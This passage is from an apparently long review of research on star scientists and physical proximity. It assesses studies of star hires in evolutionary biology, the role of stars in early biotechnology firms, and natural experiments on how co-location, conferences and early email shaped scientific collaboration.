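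The results for evolutionary biology give some reason to take the risk seriously. In the 25 departments with the highest output just before the star came, incumbents' output fell by 46%. Competition alone is unlikely to explain this fall, and some of these departments may have been ranked after an unusually good year. The 2014 version found no such fall, though its estimate of +9% was imprecise.

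### Which departments gain most

Departments outside the top 25 gained much more from hiring a star than those in the top 25. Excluding the star, their output per scientist rose by about 76%, while in the top 25 it fell by 3%. The quality of their recruits roughly tripled, while in the top 25 it rose by 55%. In the 2014 version, output outside the top 25 rose by only 17%, so which group gained more is better established than the size of the gains.

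Part of the explanation may be that a star adds proportionally more to a weak department. On average, an arriving star's accumulated points equalled 29% of the whole department's, and the share would be larger in a weak one. A department that already has famous members has less to gain from another, in knowledge or in reputation.

In 2014 Agrawal and colleagues described the benefit as greatest at mid-ranked institutions. But they compared the top 25 with all the others as one group, which cannot show whether the middle gains more than the bottom. They suggest that a star is most useful to a department that already has people in the star's area and has several posts to fill. A small department with no vacancies would get the star's own papers and perhaps a few collaborations.

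### Did the star cause the rise?

The event-study graph shows no sign that output was already rising before the star arrived, as it should have been if stars chose departments because they were improving. But the graph cannot rule out the effect of new money that arrives at the same time as the star. If a donor pays for a star and five other posts in the same year, recruitment would improve even if none of the five people hired cared about the star.

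Agrawal and colleagues test whether extra funding could explain the gains by looking at developmental biology at the same universities. A university-wide increase in funding should help both subjects, but developmental biology did not clearly improve when an evolutionary biology star arrived. The estimated effect on evolutionary biology, relative to developmental biology, was 40%. Controlling for grants from the relevant division of the National Science Foundation hardly changed the results. Neither check would detect a gift, or a promise from the dean, that was meant only for evolutionary biology.

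Letting each department follow its own trend lowers the estimated increase in output from 46% to 22% and raises the estimated improvement in recruits from 64% to 180%. Both remain statistically significant, but estimates that change this much are a poor basis for predicting what one hire would do. The main regression also uses departments that already have a star as comparisons for those about to get one, the practice Baker and colleagues warn against.

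The 2014 version also uses an instrumental variable. Stars are most likely to move six to nine years into their careers, and they tend to go where they already have coauthors. So for each department, Agrawal and colleagues count the stars who wrote with one of its members in the first five years of their careers and have since reached the stage when stars tend to move. Departments with an above-median count were 20 percentage points more likely to have hired a star.

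| Estimate with the instrument | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Output per scientist, without the star | 0.421 | 0.199 |
| Output of incumbents | −0.127 | 0.342 |
| Quality of recruits | 1.499 | 0.320 |

The first coefficient implies a rise of 52%, but with a very wide margin of error, and the estimate for incumbents is too imprecise to be useful. The instrument also has a weakness, because early coauthors who become stars could help the department without joining it, by sending it students or writing with its members from elsewhere. They could also be a sign that the department is well connected and about to do well.

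Agrawal and colleagues leave the instrument out of the published version and describe their findings as only "suggestive" of the size and nature of the effects. That seems right. The most credible finding is that departments recruit better scientists after hiring a star, because it appears in every version and the improvement begins just after the star arrives. It also fits the German evidence that departments which lost scientists in the 1930s later hired less distinguished people. But the star's reputation may not be what attracts all these recruits, since some stars negotiate posts for particular people before they agree to come.

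### A gain to the department and a gain to science

A department can double its output even if none of its existing members improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten scientists each write two papers a year. The department hires a star who writes eight, and the star helps attract three recruits who write four each, so annual output rises from 20 papers to 40. Assume for now that all four newcomers would have written just as much in their old jobs, and that the people who replace them there also write no more than they did before.

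| Papers per year | Before the hires | After the hires |
|---|---|---|
| Ten existing members | 20 | 20 |
| The star, in this department | 0 | 8 |
| Three recruits, in this department | 0 | 12 |
| Department total | 20 | 40 |
| The same four newcomers, at other universities | 20 | 0 |
| All of them together | 40 | 40 |

The department has gained 20 papers a year, but the total number written across science hasn't changed. If the three recruits each write 10% more in their new surroundings, that total rises by 1.2 papers a year, about 6% of the department's increase. But the star's former colleagues might write less, and if there are ten of them writing two papers a year each, a 6% fall would cancel the gain.

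Such losses may be real, since Agrawal and colleagues find that incumbents' output falls by 21% after a star leaves, though stars may be more likely to leave departments that are already in trouble. Most of the recruits were also established scientists. The median recruit had been publishing elsewhere for almost ten years, so most of the work that impressed the new department was done at other universities. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that their results fit a zero-sum interpretation better than one in which total output grows, but they don't consider the question settled.

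What a department gains from hiring a star depends on whether scientists do better work after they move. The main comparison in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) matches faculty members who moved with similar ones who stayed, 27,348 people in all. Output changed by less than 1% and citation impact by about 3%, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The comparison leaves out the 46% of movers who had no suitable match.

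Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Where Discovery Happens*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They follow life scientists who moved between American institutions and find that a mover's output shifts towards the average at the new institution, by about 5 to 6% for every 10% difference in average output between the two.

Both results may be right. An average over all moves can be close to zero if people who move up gain and people who move down lose. In Chandra and Xu's data, the average move was to an institution with about 9% lower output, so their estimates imply a slight fall for the average mover. Recruits to a department that has just hired a star might still gain if they come from weaker places.

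Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, say that stars explain about two-thirds of the institutional effect. This would be an important result for anyone thinking of hiring a star, but the figure is unstable. Their earlier draft, *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery* (2024), put the share at only 20 to 25%.

The method also makes the share hard to interpret. Chandra and Xu repeat their analysis using the difference in output between the two institutions' top 5% of scientists instead of all their scientists. The estimate is about 0.4, compared with up to 0.6 in the main analysis, and the ratio of the two gives the "two-thirds". But institutions with outstanding stars also tend to have better laboratories, more money and stronger students, and Chandra and Xu acknowledge that their estimate includes everything associated with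 stars. The study of evolutionary biology is more relevant to a department considering a single hire, because it measures what changes when a star arrives.

If institutions do matter this much, moving scientists between them could raise total output. Chandra and Xu's model multiplies a scientist's ability by the quality of the institution. Suppose two scientists have abilities of 4 and 2, and two institutions have qualities of 1.5 and 1. Putting the abler scientist at the better institution yields 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 8 papers, while the reverse yields 4 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 7, so concentrating talent adds one paper.

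This calculation treats each institution's quality as fixed. If much of that quality comes from the stars, it moves with them. Chandra and Xu estimate that the output of a star's coauthors falls by 30 to 80% after the star leaves their institution, though they call the estimates noisy. A university that hires a star away from another may then gain an advantage that the other loses.

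## Star scientists and the location of early biotechnology firms

Star scientists may attract new firms as well as new colleagues. In *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, Zucker, Darby and Brewer (1994) found that American biotechnology firms tended to start where and when leading gene researchers were publishing. In later studies, firms whose own scientists wrote papers with these stars had more products and employees. This evidence is weaker than that from deaths and dismissals, but it addresses whether a star's know-how reaches everyone nearby or only the people who work with the star.

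### Why firms needed the scientists

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, published the basic technique of recombinant DNA, which transfers a gene from one organism to another. Anyone could read the paper, but Zucker and colleagues argue that scientists had to learn the methods first-hand in a laboratory that already used them. Because of this barrier, which they call "natural excludability", people without the skill cannot use a discovery even if it is neither patented nor secret, so scientists can publish a result and still sell their expertise.

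Some important discoveries lack this protection. Zucker and colleagues contrast gene splicing with high-temperature superconductors, which any competent chemist could make. The first publication on those materials set off an international search for better ones, and the discoverers had no special know-how to sell.

The protection is also temporary, but Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (2002), in *Commercializing Knowledge*, explain why it can last for years. Somebody has to turn the know-how into written instructions or machines. Few people will bother if a discovery seems to have little value, and the few scientists who understand a valuable one may prefer to spend their time on further discoveries. Graduate schools eventually catch up. By the end of the 1980s, discovering a gene sequence was no longer enough for a PhD at a major American university.

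Publication records offer some support for this account. About 81% of new authors in GenBank, a public database of gene sequences, first appeared there alongside someone who had already contributed. But newcomers to most laboratory sciences start by publishing with a supervisor, so this is weak evidence that gene splicing was unusually hard to learn. In the early years, stars also wrote mainly with people at their own institution. They did so less as the techniques spread, though easier communication could have produced the same trend.

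Some of the exclusion was probably deliberate. In *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*, Zucker and Darby (1998) report that scientists were more likely to keep a collaboration within one organisation when they expected a valuable discovery. In Collins's terms, part of the tacit knowledge was concealed. A firm would have needed the scientist's cooperation whether or not the knowledge was concealed, but concealed knowledge can spread quickly once its owners decide to share it.

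### Stars and the birth of firms

Zucker and colleagues define a star as someone who, by 1990, had reported more than 40 genetic sequences or published roughly 20 or more articles reporting them. The working paper counts 337 stars worldwide, while the published 1998 article and later studies count 327. The stars were about 0.7% of authors who reported sequences, a much stricter cutoff than the 5% in *Superstar Extinction*, but they made 17.3% of the discoveries. A star counts as active in a given year only if they published at least three articles reporting sequences in the three years ending with that year.

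The study covers 751 American biotechnology enterprises. Of these, 511 were new independent firms, 150 were new units of existing companies, and the other 90 did not fit clearly into either group. Zucker and colleagues divide the country into 183 economic regions and predict how many enterprises started in each region in each year from 1976 to 1989. For the years up to 1985, the main equation is

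log(expected new firms) = constant + 0.394*S* − 0.016*S*² + 0.254*U* − 0.028*V* + other terms

where *S* is the number of active stars in the region, *U* is the number of universities with a top-rated programme in a relevant area of biology, and *V* is the number of venture capital firms. The other terms include the number of faculty with federal grants, the stars' active collaborators, total employment and average earnings. The squared term allows each additional star to matter less than the one before.

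| One more in the region | Coefficient | Standard error | Change in expected new firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active star (the region's first) | 0.394 | 0.052 | +46% |
| University with a top-rated programme | 0.254 | 0.070 | +29% |
| Venture capital firm | −0.028 | 0.004 | −2.8% |
| Venture capital firm, leaving out all measures of science | 0.017 | 0.004 | +1.7% |

The 46% increase includes the effect of the squared term. If a region would otherwise get one new biotechnology firm every five years, the first active star would raise the rate to about one every three and a half years. Each additional star adds less, and the equation predicts no further gain beyond about twelve.

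The link almost disappears after 1985, when a region's first star is associated with only about 3% more new firms. Zucker and colleagues' explanation is that know-how had spread, so founders no longer needed one of the few people who originally had it. Another possibility is that by then founders were drawn mainly to existing clusters of firms, with their suppliers and experienced staff.

Biotechnology firms seem to have started where investors were, as many people believed, but the coefficient for venture capital becomes negative when the equation includes the scientists. This is puzzling because it would imply that investors discouraged new firms. Zucker and colleagues suggest that firms in places with many investors may have been larger and used up more stars each. But they find the same negative coefficient for new units of existing companies, which venture capitalists do not normally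 finance. Grabmeier's *Biotech Firms Develop Where Star Scientists Worked, Study Shows*, an Ohio State University press release about the published article, reports no relation between venture capital and new firms. The change of sign shows how much a coefficient can depend on which local conditions the equation includes. The coefficient for stars may also be misleading, because the equation may still omit something important.

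Venture capital could have mattered nationally even if the number of local investors made no difference. About 74% of American biotechnology enterprises began as independent firms, compared with 5% in Japan, which had no significant venture capital industry. The 2001 working paper version of *Commercializing Knowledge* also reports that firms with venture capital funding were usually more successful.

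In a second analysis, Zucker and colleagues use the stars active between 1976 and 1980 to predict how many biotechnology enterprises each region had at the start of 1990. The coefficient for stars is again large, at 0.378 (standard error 0.042), but the coefficient for their collaborators is −0.154 (0.021). Zucker and colleagues suggest that training collaborators may have diverted stars' energy from starting firms. Mentoring may well have this effect, but the coefficient for collaborators is unstable. In the yearly analysis, it is close to zero before 1986 and positive afterwards.

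### Firms whose scientists worked with stars

A common explanation for clusters of firms is that ideas circulate freely among people who live and work near each other. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1992) tested this by comparing the locations of patents with those of the earlier patents they cite. This study and related work by Jaffe found that inventors tend to build on research done nearby. But a citation doesn't show whether the inventor heard about the earlier work at a seminar, hired one of the people who did it or paid for their help.

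Zucker and Darby doubt that what they call "barroom gossip" explains the success of biotechnology firms. The stars they interviewed knew what their discoveries were worth, and used them to start firms or to bargain with existing ones. Their rewards were often shares in the firm and could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The firms paid for the know-how that their staff gained from the stars.

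A study of California firms is a more direct test. Firms near universities with productive stars had more products in development, as the theory of free circulation predicts, but this advantage came entirely from the firms whose scientists had written papers with the stars. Zucker and Darby treat a joint paper as a sign that the two sides had worked together in the laboratory and shared an interest in the result. *Intellectual Capital and the Firm* (Zucker, Darby and Armstrong, 1994), an early version of the study, concludes that contracts and ownership tied the firms to these scientists and helped determine how fast the firms grew.

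In *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, a 1995 working paper, Zucker and Darby estimated that for every nine papers a firm's scientists wrote with an academic star, the firm had about three more products in development, one more on the market and 1,550 more employees. A few very successful firms could account for much of these differences. Genentech, where Boyer was a vice president, had about 20 times as many joint papers with leading academics as Centocor, although both were among the ten most valuable biotechnology firms in 1994. This kind of estimate attributes to the joint papers any part of Genentech's growth that the other variables do not explain.

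Seven of those ten firms had published with a star, and nine had published with someone from one of the 112 American universities with the most federal research funding. *Commercializing Knowledge* uses this second, much larger group to test whether firms needed stars in particular. Joint papers with stars were associated with more patents and more citations per patent, even after accounting for joint papers with other scientists at the 112 universities. For products and employment, Zucker and colleagues could not separate the two groups, because firms that worked with one tended to work with the other. A firm may therefore have needed a good university scientist, but not necessarily a star, to bring a product to market.

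It is also unclear whether joint work made the firms successful. A firm with good prospects can offer a star more money and more interesting problems. Zucker, Darby and Maximo Torero found that highly cited stars were the most likely to begin publishing with a firm, so firms and stars did not pair up at random. A joint paper is also partly a measure of success, since failed projects are less likely to produce one.

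Evidence from Japan helps separate the effect of working with a star from the effect of being located nearby. Professors at Japan's national universities could not start firms on the side, so companies sent employees to work in the professors' laboratories. Zucker and Darby find that joint work with stars was associated with about as much commercial success as in the United States, but that the benefits were less concentrated near the universities. The employees could take what they had learned back to a company in another city. Like Collins's laser builders, these companies may have needed to work alongside an expert for a time, but not to be permanently located nearby.

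Stars could also have little commercial influence on nearby firms. Europe had a substantial share of the world's stars but fewer than 10% of the stars who published with firms or as their employees. Zucker and Darby think this may be because many European stars worked at national research institutes, whose rules tended to keep them away from business. The comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in many other ways.

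### Whether stars caused the clusters

Stars and firms may both have gone to places that were good for biotechnology. The 1994 study controls for several local conditions, but it has no fixed effects for regions, so it largely compares places like San Francisco and Boston with places that had little biology of any kind. It also measures the quality of universities only once, around 1980, while the number of active stars changes every year. If a region's universities expanded all their work in biology during the 1980s, the star count would rise, and the estimated effect of stars could include firms that the wider expansion had attracted.

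The coefficient for stars falls from 0.394 to 0.255 when Zucker and colleagues add the number of biotechnology enterprises already in the region, the national total and a time trend. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether existing firms attract new ones or whether old and new firms are both responding to something missing from the data. The coefficient for stars is open to the same doubt, because stars and firms may both be responding to an omitted factor.

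Another problem is that Zucker and colleagues chose the stars with hindsight, using discoveries up to 1990. A researcher who got money and equipment from a local firm in 1982 would have had a better chance of reporting 40 sequences by the end of the decade, in which case the firm helped to create the star. Using stars who were active by 1980 to predict the number of firms in 1990 does not fully solve this, because their work after 1980 still helped them to qualify.

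Zucker and Darby's results suggest that the problem could be serious. In a 1996 article, they found that stars with both patents and ties to firms were cited 9.17 times as often per year as stars with neither. Much of that gap presumably reflects firms' preference for the best scientists. But the same stars published more papers, and more highly cited ones, while they worked with firms than before or afterwards. Zucker and Darby infer that commercial work gave the stars extra resources for research. If so, working with firms raised the output that the study uses to identify stars.

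The results also come from a short period. Zucker and Darby estimate that the stars' knowledge was exceptionally valuable for about 10 to 15 years after the 1973 discovery. In an established field, good graduate programmes teach the main methods, so a star would have much less know-how that a firm could not get elsewhere.

In *Movement of Star Scientists and Engineers and High-Tech Firm Entry*, a 2006 working paper revised in 2013, Zucker and Darby tested whether the pattern extends beyond biotechnology. They followed 5,401 of the world's most cited scientists and engineers from 1981 to 2004, in fields that included computing, semiconductors and nanotechnology. They also counted the firms, new or existing, that began working in each field in 179 American regions and 25 countries. Places with more stars in a field generally had more firms enter it, even after accounting for local university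 papers, highly cited papers and university patents. Those other measures had weaker and less consistent effects. Zucker and Darby conclude that the stars themselves matter, and not just their published discoveries.

This study improves on the earlier one because some of its regressions include a fixed effect for each region and use the previous year's number of stars. But Zucker and Darby also find that stars tended to move from places with few others in their discipline to places with many. If the same growing centres also attracted firms, stars could have arrived shortly before the firms without drawing them there. A more convincing test would track firm entry after a star's sudden death or a move unrelated to local prospects. The study of émigré chemists came closer, but it compared fields of invention rather than regions, so it cannot show where firms would have started.

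## Experiments on physical proximity between scientists

Biotechnology firms seemed to benefit from working with star scientists, and much less from being near them. But people may need to be near each other to start working together. Several studies test this using events that changed the distance between people for reasons unrelated to their work, such as asbestos removal, random room assignments and a hurricane. Proximity affected who worked with whom and, to some extent, what they worked on. There is very little evidence on whether it made anyone a better researcher.

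### Starting to work together

Proximity could make it easier to find a suitable collaborator (lower search costs). It could also make it easier to work together, for example by simplifying the arrangement of meetings and the explanation of complicated results (lower execution costs). Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, points out that these two explanations predict different outcomes when one collaborator moves away. If proximity mainly helped the pair find each other, they should keep collaborating, but if it mainly made working together easier, their joint work should decline.

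Catalini tests this on the Jussieu campus in Paris, which houses a large science university. France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its dangers. Between 1997 and 2014, asbestos removal forced the campus's laboratories to move in five waves. A separate public body ran the operation, and the laboratories often had to leave at short notice and had little say in where they went.

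Catalini used 39,527 papers published between 1980 and 2010 to find out which laboratories wrote together. Two laboratories count as co-located if they are in the same tower or in the same building connecting two towers. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories together and separated 248. The main equation is

joint paper = pair effect + year effect + β₁ × after coming together + β₂ × after separation + error

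where "joint paper" is 1 if the two laboratories published together that year and 0 otherwise, and the pair effect is a fixed effect. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, calculated from the standard errors.

| Outcome for a pair of laboratories | After coming together | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a joint paper in a given year, in percentage points | +1.5 (0.4 to 2.5) | +1.0 (−0.7 to 2.8) |
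| Number of joint papers, among pairs that ever collaborated | +143% (40% to 321%) | −36% (−66% to 18%) |
| Joint papers in the most-cited quarter, in years when the pair published together | +0.43 (0.10 to 0.75) | −0.34 (−0.66 to −0.02) |

In an average year, only 0.4% of all pairs published together, so an extra 1.5 percentage points among pairs that became neighbours is a large proportional increase. Catalini describes it as making collaboration 3.5 times more likely. The increase began at least two years after the move. There was no sign of it beforehand, so laboratories probably did not move next to groups they had already started working with.

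Catalini concludes that search costs matter most for who collaborates, because separating laboratories had no clear effect. This is weak evidence that separation is unimportant, since it may have reduced the number of joint papers by as much as two-thirds. For laboratories that already worked on similar topics, separation lowered the chance of a joint paper by about 2 percentage points (standard error 1.1), a borderline significant effect.

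A second study, *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017), looks at search costs alone. The team worked with Harvard Medical School on a competition for $800,000 in medical imaging grants. Every application needed at least one member who had attended an information evening in early 2012. The 402 participants each came on one of three evenings and were randomly assigned to one of four rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes they took turns presenting posters of their ideas and looking at other people's. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so two people from different rooms mainly lacked a chance to talk to each other.

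Boudreau and colleagues report that pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs who had attended on the same evening but in different rooms (0.28% compared with 0.16%). But only 19 pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and given the standard error, the true effect could be anything from a slight fall to an increase of about 160%.

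All of the increase came from pairs in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. About 1.3% of these pairs applied together if they had shared a room (11 pairs), compared with 0.4% if they had not (9 pairs). For pairs from different areas, the rate was 0.14% either way. At Jussieu, becoming neighbours seemed to have a larger effect on laboratories with dissimilar topics (1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for similar topics), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The Harvard participants had only about five weeks to write an application, which would have favoured partners who already understood each other's work.

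A cancelled conference gives similar evidence on a larger scale. The American Political Science Association called off its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme had already appeared, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) could identify the people due to attend. *Lost in the Storm* compares them with participants in the association's earlier meetings and in a similar political science conference that took place every year. The data cover 17,467 academics.

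About 15.6% of participants later wrote a paper with someone else at their conference, excluding anyone they had presented a paper with there. The cancellation reduced this share by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.9), or about 16%. The decline is clear only for collaborations between institutions. The chance of writing with someone who had presented on the same broad theme fell by about half. As at Harvard, meeting in person mattered most for people who already shared interests.

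However, the political scientists do not seem to have written fewer papers overall. The estimated fall is 0.01 papers per person over two years, with a standard error of 0.02. Campos and colleagues also found signs that people worked with other co-authors in place of those they would have met. A department or funder that counts new partnerships after an event will therefore overstate its benefits, because some of those partnerships replace ones that would have formed elsewhere.

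### The topics they chose

Catalini quotes the economist Robert Solow, who had expected to make a career in statistics and probability models. Solow's office was next to Paul Samuelson's, and their regular conversations drew Solow towards mainstream economics. Both later won the Nobel Prize. Counting only their joint papers would miss most of this influence.

To measure such changes, Catalini compares the works that two laboratories cite, leaving out any papers they wrote together. If **x** and **y** list how often each laboratory cites each work, their similarity is

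similarity = (**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| |**y**|)

which is 0 if they cite nothing in common and 1 if they cite the same works in the same proportions. For example, if each laboratory cites three works once and two of the three are the same, the similarity is 2/(√3 × √3), or about 0.67. The average at Jussieu was only 0.17.

Laboratories that became neighbours began to cite more of the same literature after two years or more, and after five years they were about 20% more similar. Separated laboratories became less similar, even though they had been unusually similar just before the move. Neighbours also began to publish in journals that were new to them but familiar to the other laboratory. These changes are among the clearest signs of knowledge spillover in the proximity studies, though a laboratory may cite more of its neighbour's literature without doing better work.

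Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, looked for similar changes among the Harvard participants. Electronic badges, which worked for 306 people, recorded who had talked face to face for at least a minute. Lane and colleagues then followed these people's publications from 2013 to 2018 and counted how often one member of a pair took up subject headings that only the other had used before the event.

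On average, sharing a room made no clear difference, but it did for pairs whose earlier work overlapped moderately. Lane and colleagues estimate that talking nearly doubled the share of subject headings that passed between these pairs, from 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six new headings per person, roughly as many as librarians attach to a single paper. The change in direction is therefore small, since one minor paper on a new topic could account for it. People with very similar interests may have had little new to tell each other, and people with almost nothing in common may have found each other's ideas hard to use.

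### The quality of the joint work

After two laboratories at Jussieu became neighbours, more of their joint papers reached the most-cited quarter of their field, and after they were separated, fewer did. Catalini attributes this to execution costs, since people can put more effort into a promising idea when they can meet easily. They may also pursue weak ideas that would not have been worth the trouble at a distance. The number of least-cited papers also rose slightly, though this increase was statistically unclear.

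The comparison uses a fixed effect for each pair and includes only years in which the pair published together, so it depends on laboratories that did so both before and after a move. Because these laboratories already knew each other, the result supports Catalini's view that proximity can help with the work itself. But the estimate comes from a small and unusual group, and it provides little evidence about the quality of partnerships that the moves created.

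The Harvard experiment provides no evidence that sharing a room led to better work. Reviewers, who did not know who had written the applications, gave similar scores to pairs who had shared a room and pairs who had not. Over the next six years, pairs who had shared a room wrote an average of 0.007 fewer papers together than other pairs (standard error 0.014). Pairs averaged only 0.03 joint papers, so the estimate doesn't rule out an increase of around two-thirds.

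Lane and colleagues emphasise a much more impressive estimate, that people who talked went on to write 1.2 more papers together if their fields partly overlapped. Only about 300 pairs (1.9%) had partly overlapping fields, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6. Sharing a room added about 0.2 papers per pair in this group. The 1.2 is an instrumental-variable estimate, calculated by attributing that whole increase to the roughly one in six pairs who talked because they shared a room.

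For people in the same field, the same method implies that talking led to about one fewer joint paper and three fewer citations of each other's work. It also predicts −2.2 citations between those who talked, which is impossible, so the size of these effects isn't reliable. In the simpler comparison between rooms, same-field pairs who had shared a room still cited each other about 0.4 times less over six years than those who had not (standard error 0.17). Lane and colleagues suspect competition, since a scientist who learns that someone else has a similar project may be less keen to draw attention to it. Pairs of this kind had been the most likely to apply for a grant together a few weeks after the event, so early joint applications are a poor guide to what a meeting will eventually produce.

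In political science, joint papers by people who had been due to attend the cancelled meeting appeared in journals ranked about five places lower, out of 149, and were 9 percentage points less likely to appear in a journal in the top quarter. Campos and colleagues think that conferences help people find better partners outside their usual circle. Another possible explanation is that co-authors improve a paper by discussing it at the conference. Campos and colleagues tested this using co-authored papers on the programme, and found that the cancellation did no more harm when at least two authors would have attended than when only one would have. But the test of journal quality includes only 206 published papers, too few to rule out a benefit from discussion.

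### How close people need to be

Laboratories at Jussieu were on average only 170 metres apart, yet moving into the same building still increased joint work between them. For the laboratories whose floor Catalini could identify, the effect was about twice as large if they also shared a floor.

The most precise evidence on distance comes from companies. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2024), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 start-ups that shared a five-storey building in the United States between 2014 and 2017. The start-ups did not choose their offices. NBER's summary of the study, *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, calls the assignment of offices random, while Roche and colleagues use the weaker word "exogenous", meaning unrelated to the outcome.

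In this study, a spillover occurs when a start-up adopts a web technology that another start-up in the building already uses. Having an office within 20 metres of the other start-up raised the chance of this by 3 to 3.5 percentage points. Start-ups more than 20 metres apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors did, except that at 21 to 30 metres the chance still rose by over 4 points if the two shared a common area. Neighbours also attended more of the building's social events together. Both findings suggest that distance matters mainly because it affects how often people talk.

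The 20-metre limit may not apply to research, because a start-up can copy a web tool after one conversation, whereas a scientist may need months to learn a method. Still, it shows that an effect can disappear within a single floor, which could help explain why a star's death harmed co-authors at the same institution no more than other co-authors. Most people at a large university work far more than 20 metres from each other, so a benefit limited to the same corridor would be hard to detect in that comparison.

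Putting scientists as close together as possible doesn't always make them more likely to collaborate. At Harvard, people with adjacent posters were no more likely to apply together than others in the room. At the political science conference, the cancellation had no detectable effect on collaboration between people who were due to speak in the same session. Once people can easily talk to each other, being a few metres closer may make no difference.

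### Brief meetings and permanent neighbours

A 90-minute session and a four-day conference each changed some people's choice of collaborators, although the evidence for the session is weaker. Permanent co-location is an expensive way to introduce people, because an office has the same few neighbours for years, whereas a conference offers hundreds of possible partners in a few days.

Permanent neighbours can also take the place of other collaborators. While a laboratory at Jussieu was away from its original location, the share of its on-campus collaborators who came from neighbouring laboratories rose by 1.6 percentage points. The share from elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points, and the laboratory did more of its work internally. Catalini suggests the moves gave laboratories less suitable neighbours than they would have chosen. These figures compare whole laboratories over time, so they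 could also reflect other effects of the moves.

In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy concludes from Catalini's study and related work that proximity matters a lot for starting and consolidating relationships, but much less once they exist. That is a reasonable reading, but "consolidating" may take a long time. The laboratories that kept collaborating after separation had often been neighbours for years, so this does not show that a brief introduction would have been enough. Their research topics also diverged, and they wrote fewer highly cited papers together. Studies of remote work provide more evidence on how well colleagues with existing relationships work at a distance.

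Longer contact seems most useful where the benefits take time to appear. At Jussieu, joint papers and shared literature both increased only after two years or more, so a department that judged a new seating plan after one year would probably conclude that it had failed. But none of these studies directly compares short and long contact. The Jussieu result concerns whole laboratories that publish together, and the Harvard result concerns individuals who apply for one grant, so we cannot tell from the sizes of these effects how much more a year in the same building achieves than an evening in the same room.

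### Whether anyone becomes a better researcher

Most of these studies measure what happens between two people or two groups, so they can miss changes in a scientist's own work. Suppose a doctoral student moves next door to an excellent scientist, learns to choose better problems and writes three outstanding papers alone. The main analyses of the Jussieu and Harvard data would count this as a case in which proximity had no effect on joint work. They would count a joint paper as a success even if the student had dropped a good project to help with a neighbour's mediocre one.

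The neighbours were also mostly ordinary colleagues rather than stars, and few of the comparisons separate junior from senior people. About 73% of the Harvard participants were faculty members, and the rest were postdoctoral or clinical fellows. Campos and colleagues did check whether missing the conference made people without publications less likely to publish later, but the effects were weak and varied in direction.

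Conferences may also help junior researchers by getting their papers cited. De Leon and McQuillin used the same cancelled meeting to estimate that presenting a paper at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by 5 percentage points. An earlier version of their study found larger effects for early-career scholars and for people at lower-ranked universities. Citations help someone looking for a job, but presenting a paper may not make it any better.

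An experiment at a sales firm shows what a more direct test of learning between colleagues would look like. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues encouraged employees to seek advice from a randomly chosen partner in structured meetings. The employees' sales rose by more than 15% on average, and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Because the experiment measured each person's own sales, it is much better evidence of learning than a count of joint projects. It changed what colleagues talked about and who asked for help, but not how far apart they sat. Research skills take longer to learn and are harder to measure than sales, so the 15% figure can't be used to predict how much junior scientists would gain. But a similar experiment could randomly assign junior scientists to senior ones and, several years later, compare the work the junior scientists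 do without their senior partners.

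## The internet, remote work and the value of being in the same place

Much of the best evidence on colleagues predates email. The German dismissals took place in 1933, and the study of collaborators who lost a star begins with deaths in 1979. If scientists can now do by email or video what used to require being in the same place, these studies overstate what working in the same place is worth today. But easier communication could also make it worth more, because people who communicate more start more projects and have more reasons to meet. Studies of university research suggest that a position at a leading department became less valuable between the 1970s and the 1990s. Studies of new ideas and of training suggest that being together still has some value, mostly for junior people.

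### Universities that joined an early computer network

BITNET was a forerunner of the internet that gave American universities email, mailing lists and file transfer. Three universities had joined by the end of 1981, 66 by 1984 and 225 by 1990. In *Restructuring Research* (a 2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2008), Agrawal and Goldfarb used this gradual spread to test whether the network led universities to work together. They checked whether each possible pair among 270 universities had published together in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. Their regression, like the one in Catalini's study of Jussieu, has fixed effects for each pair and each year. It estimates how much more often two universities published together once both had joined.

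Connecting two universities to the network raised their rate of collaboration by about 40% (95% confidence interval roughly 17% to 64%). The rise began the year after both had joined, with no sign of it beforehand. Collaboration did not change when only one had joined, which makes sense because email requires both to be connected. The absolute effect is tiny, about seven more collaborating pairs per 10,000 each year, because researchers at most pairs of universities never wrote together.

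The gains went mainly to universities in the middle third by federal research funding. Their collaboration with top universities rose by 133%, and they were the only group whose total publications increased. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let universities divide the work, so that a leading university could win the grant and run the expensive equipment, then send the data elsewhere for analysis.

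Among pairs of top and middle universities, the effect of email was several times larger for those within 100 kilometres of each other, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University. This is unexpected, because distant pairs had spent the most on telephone calls and travel and so should have benefited most. People who could easily meet seem to have used email in addition to face-to-face contact rather than as a replacement for it.

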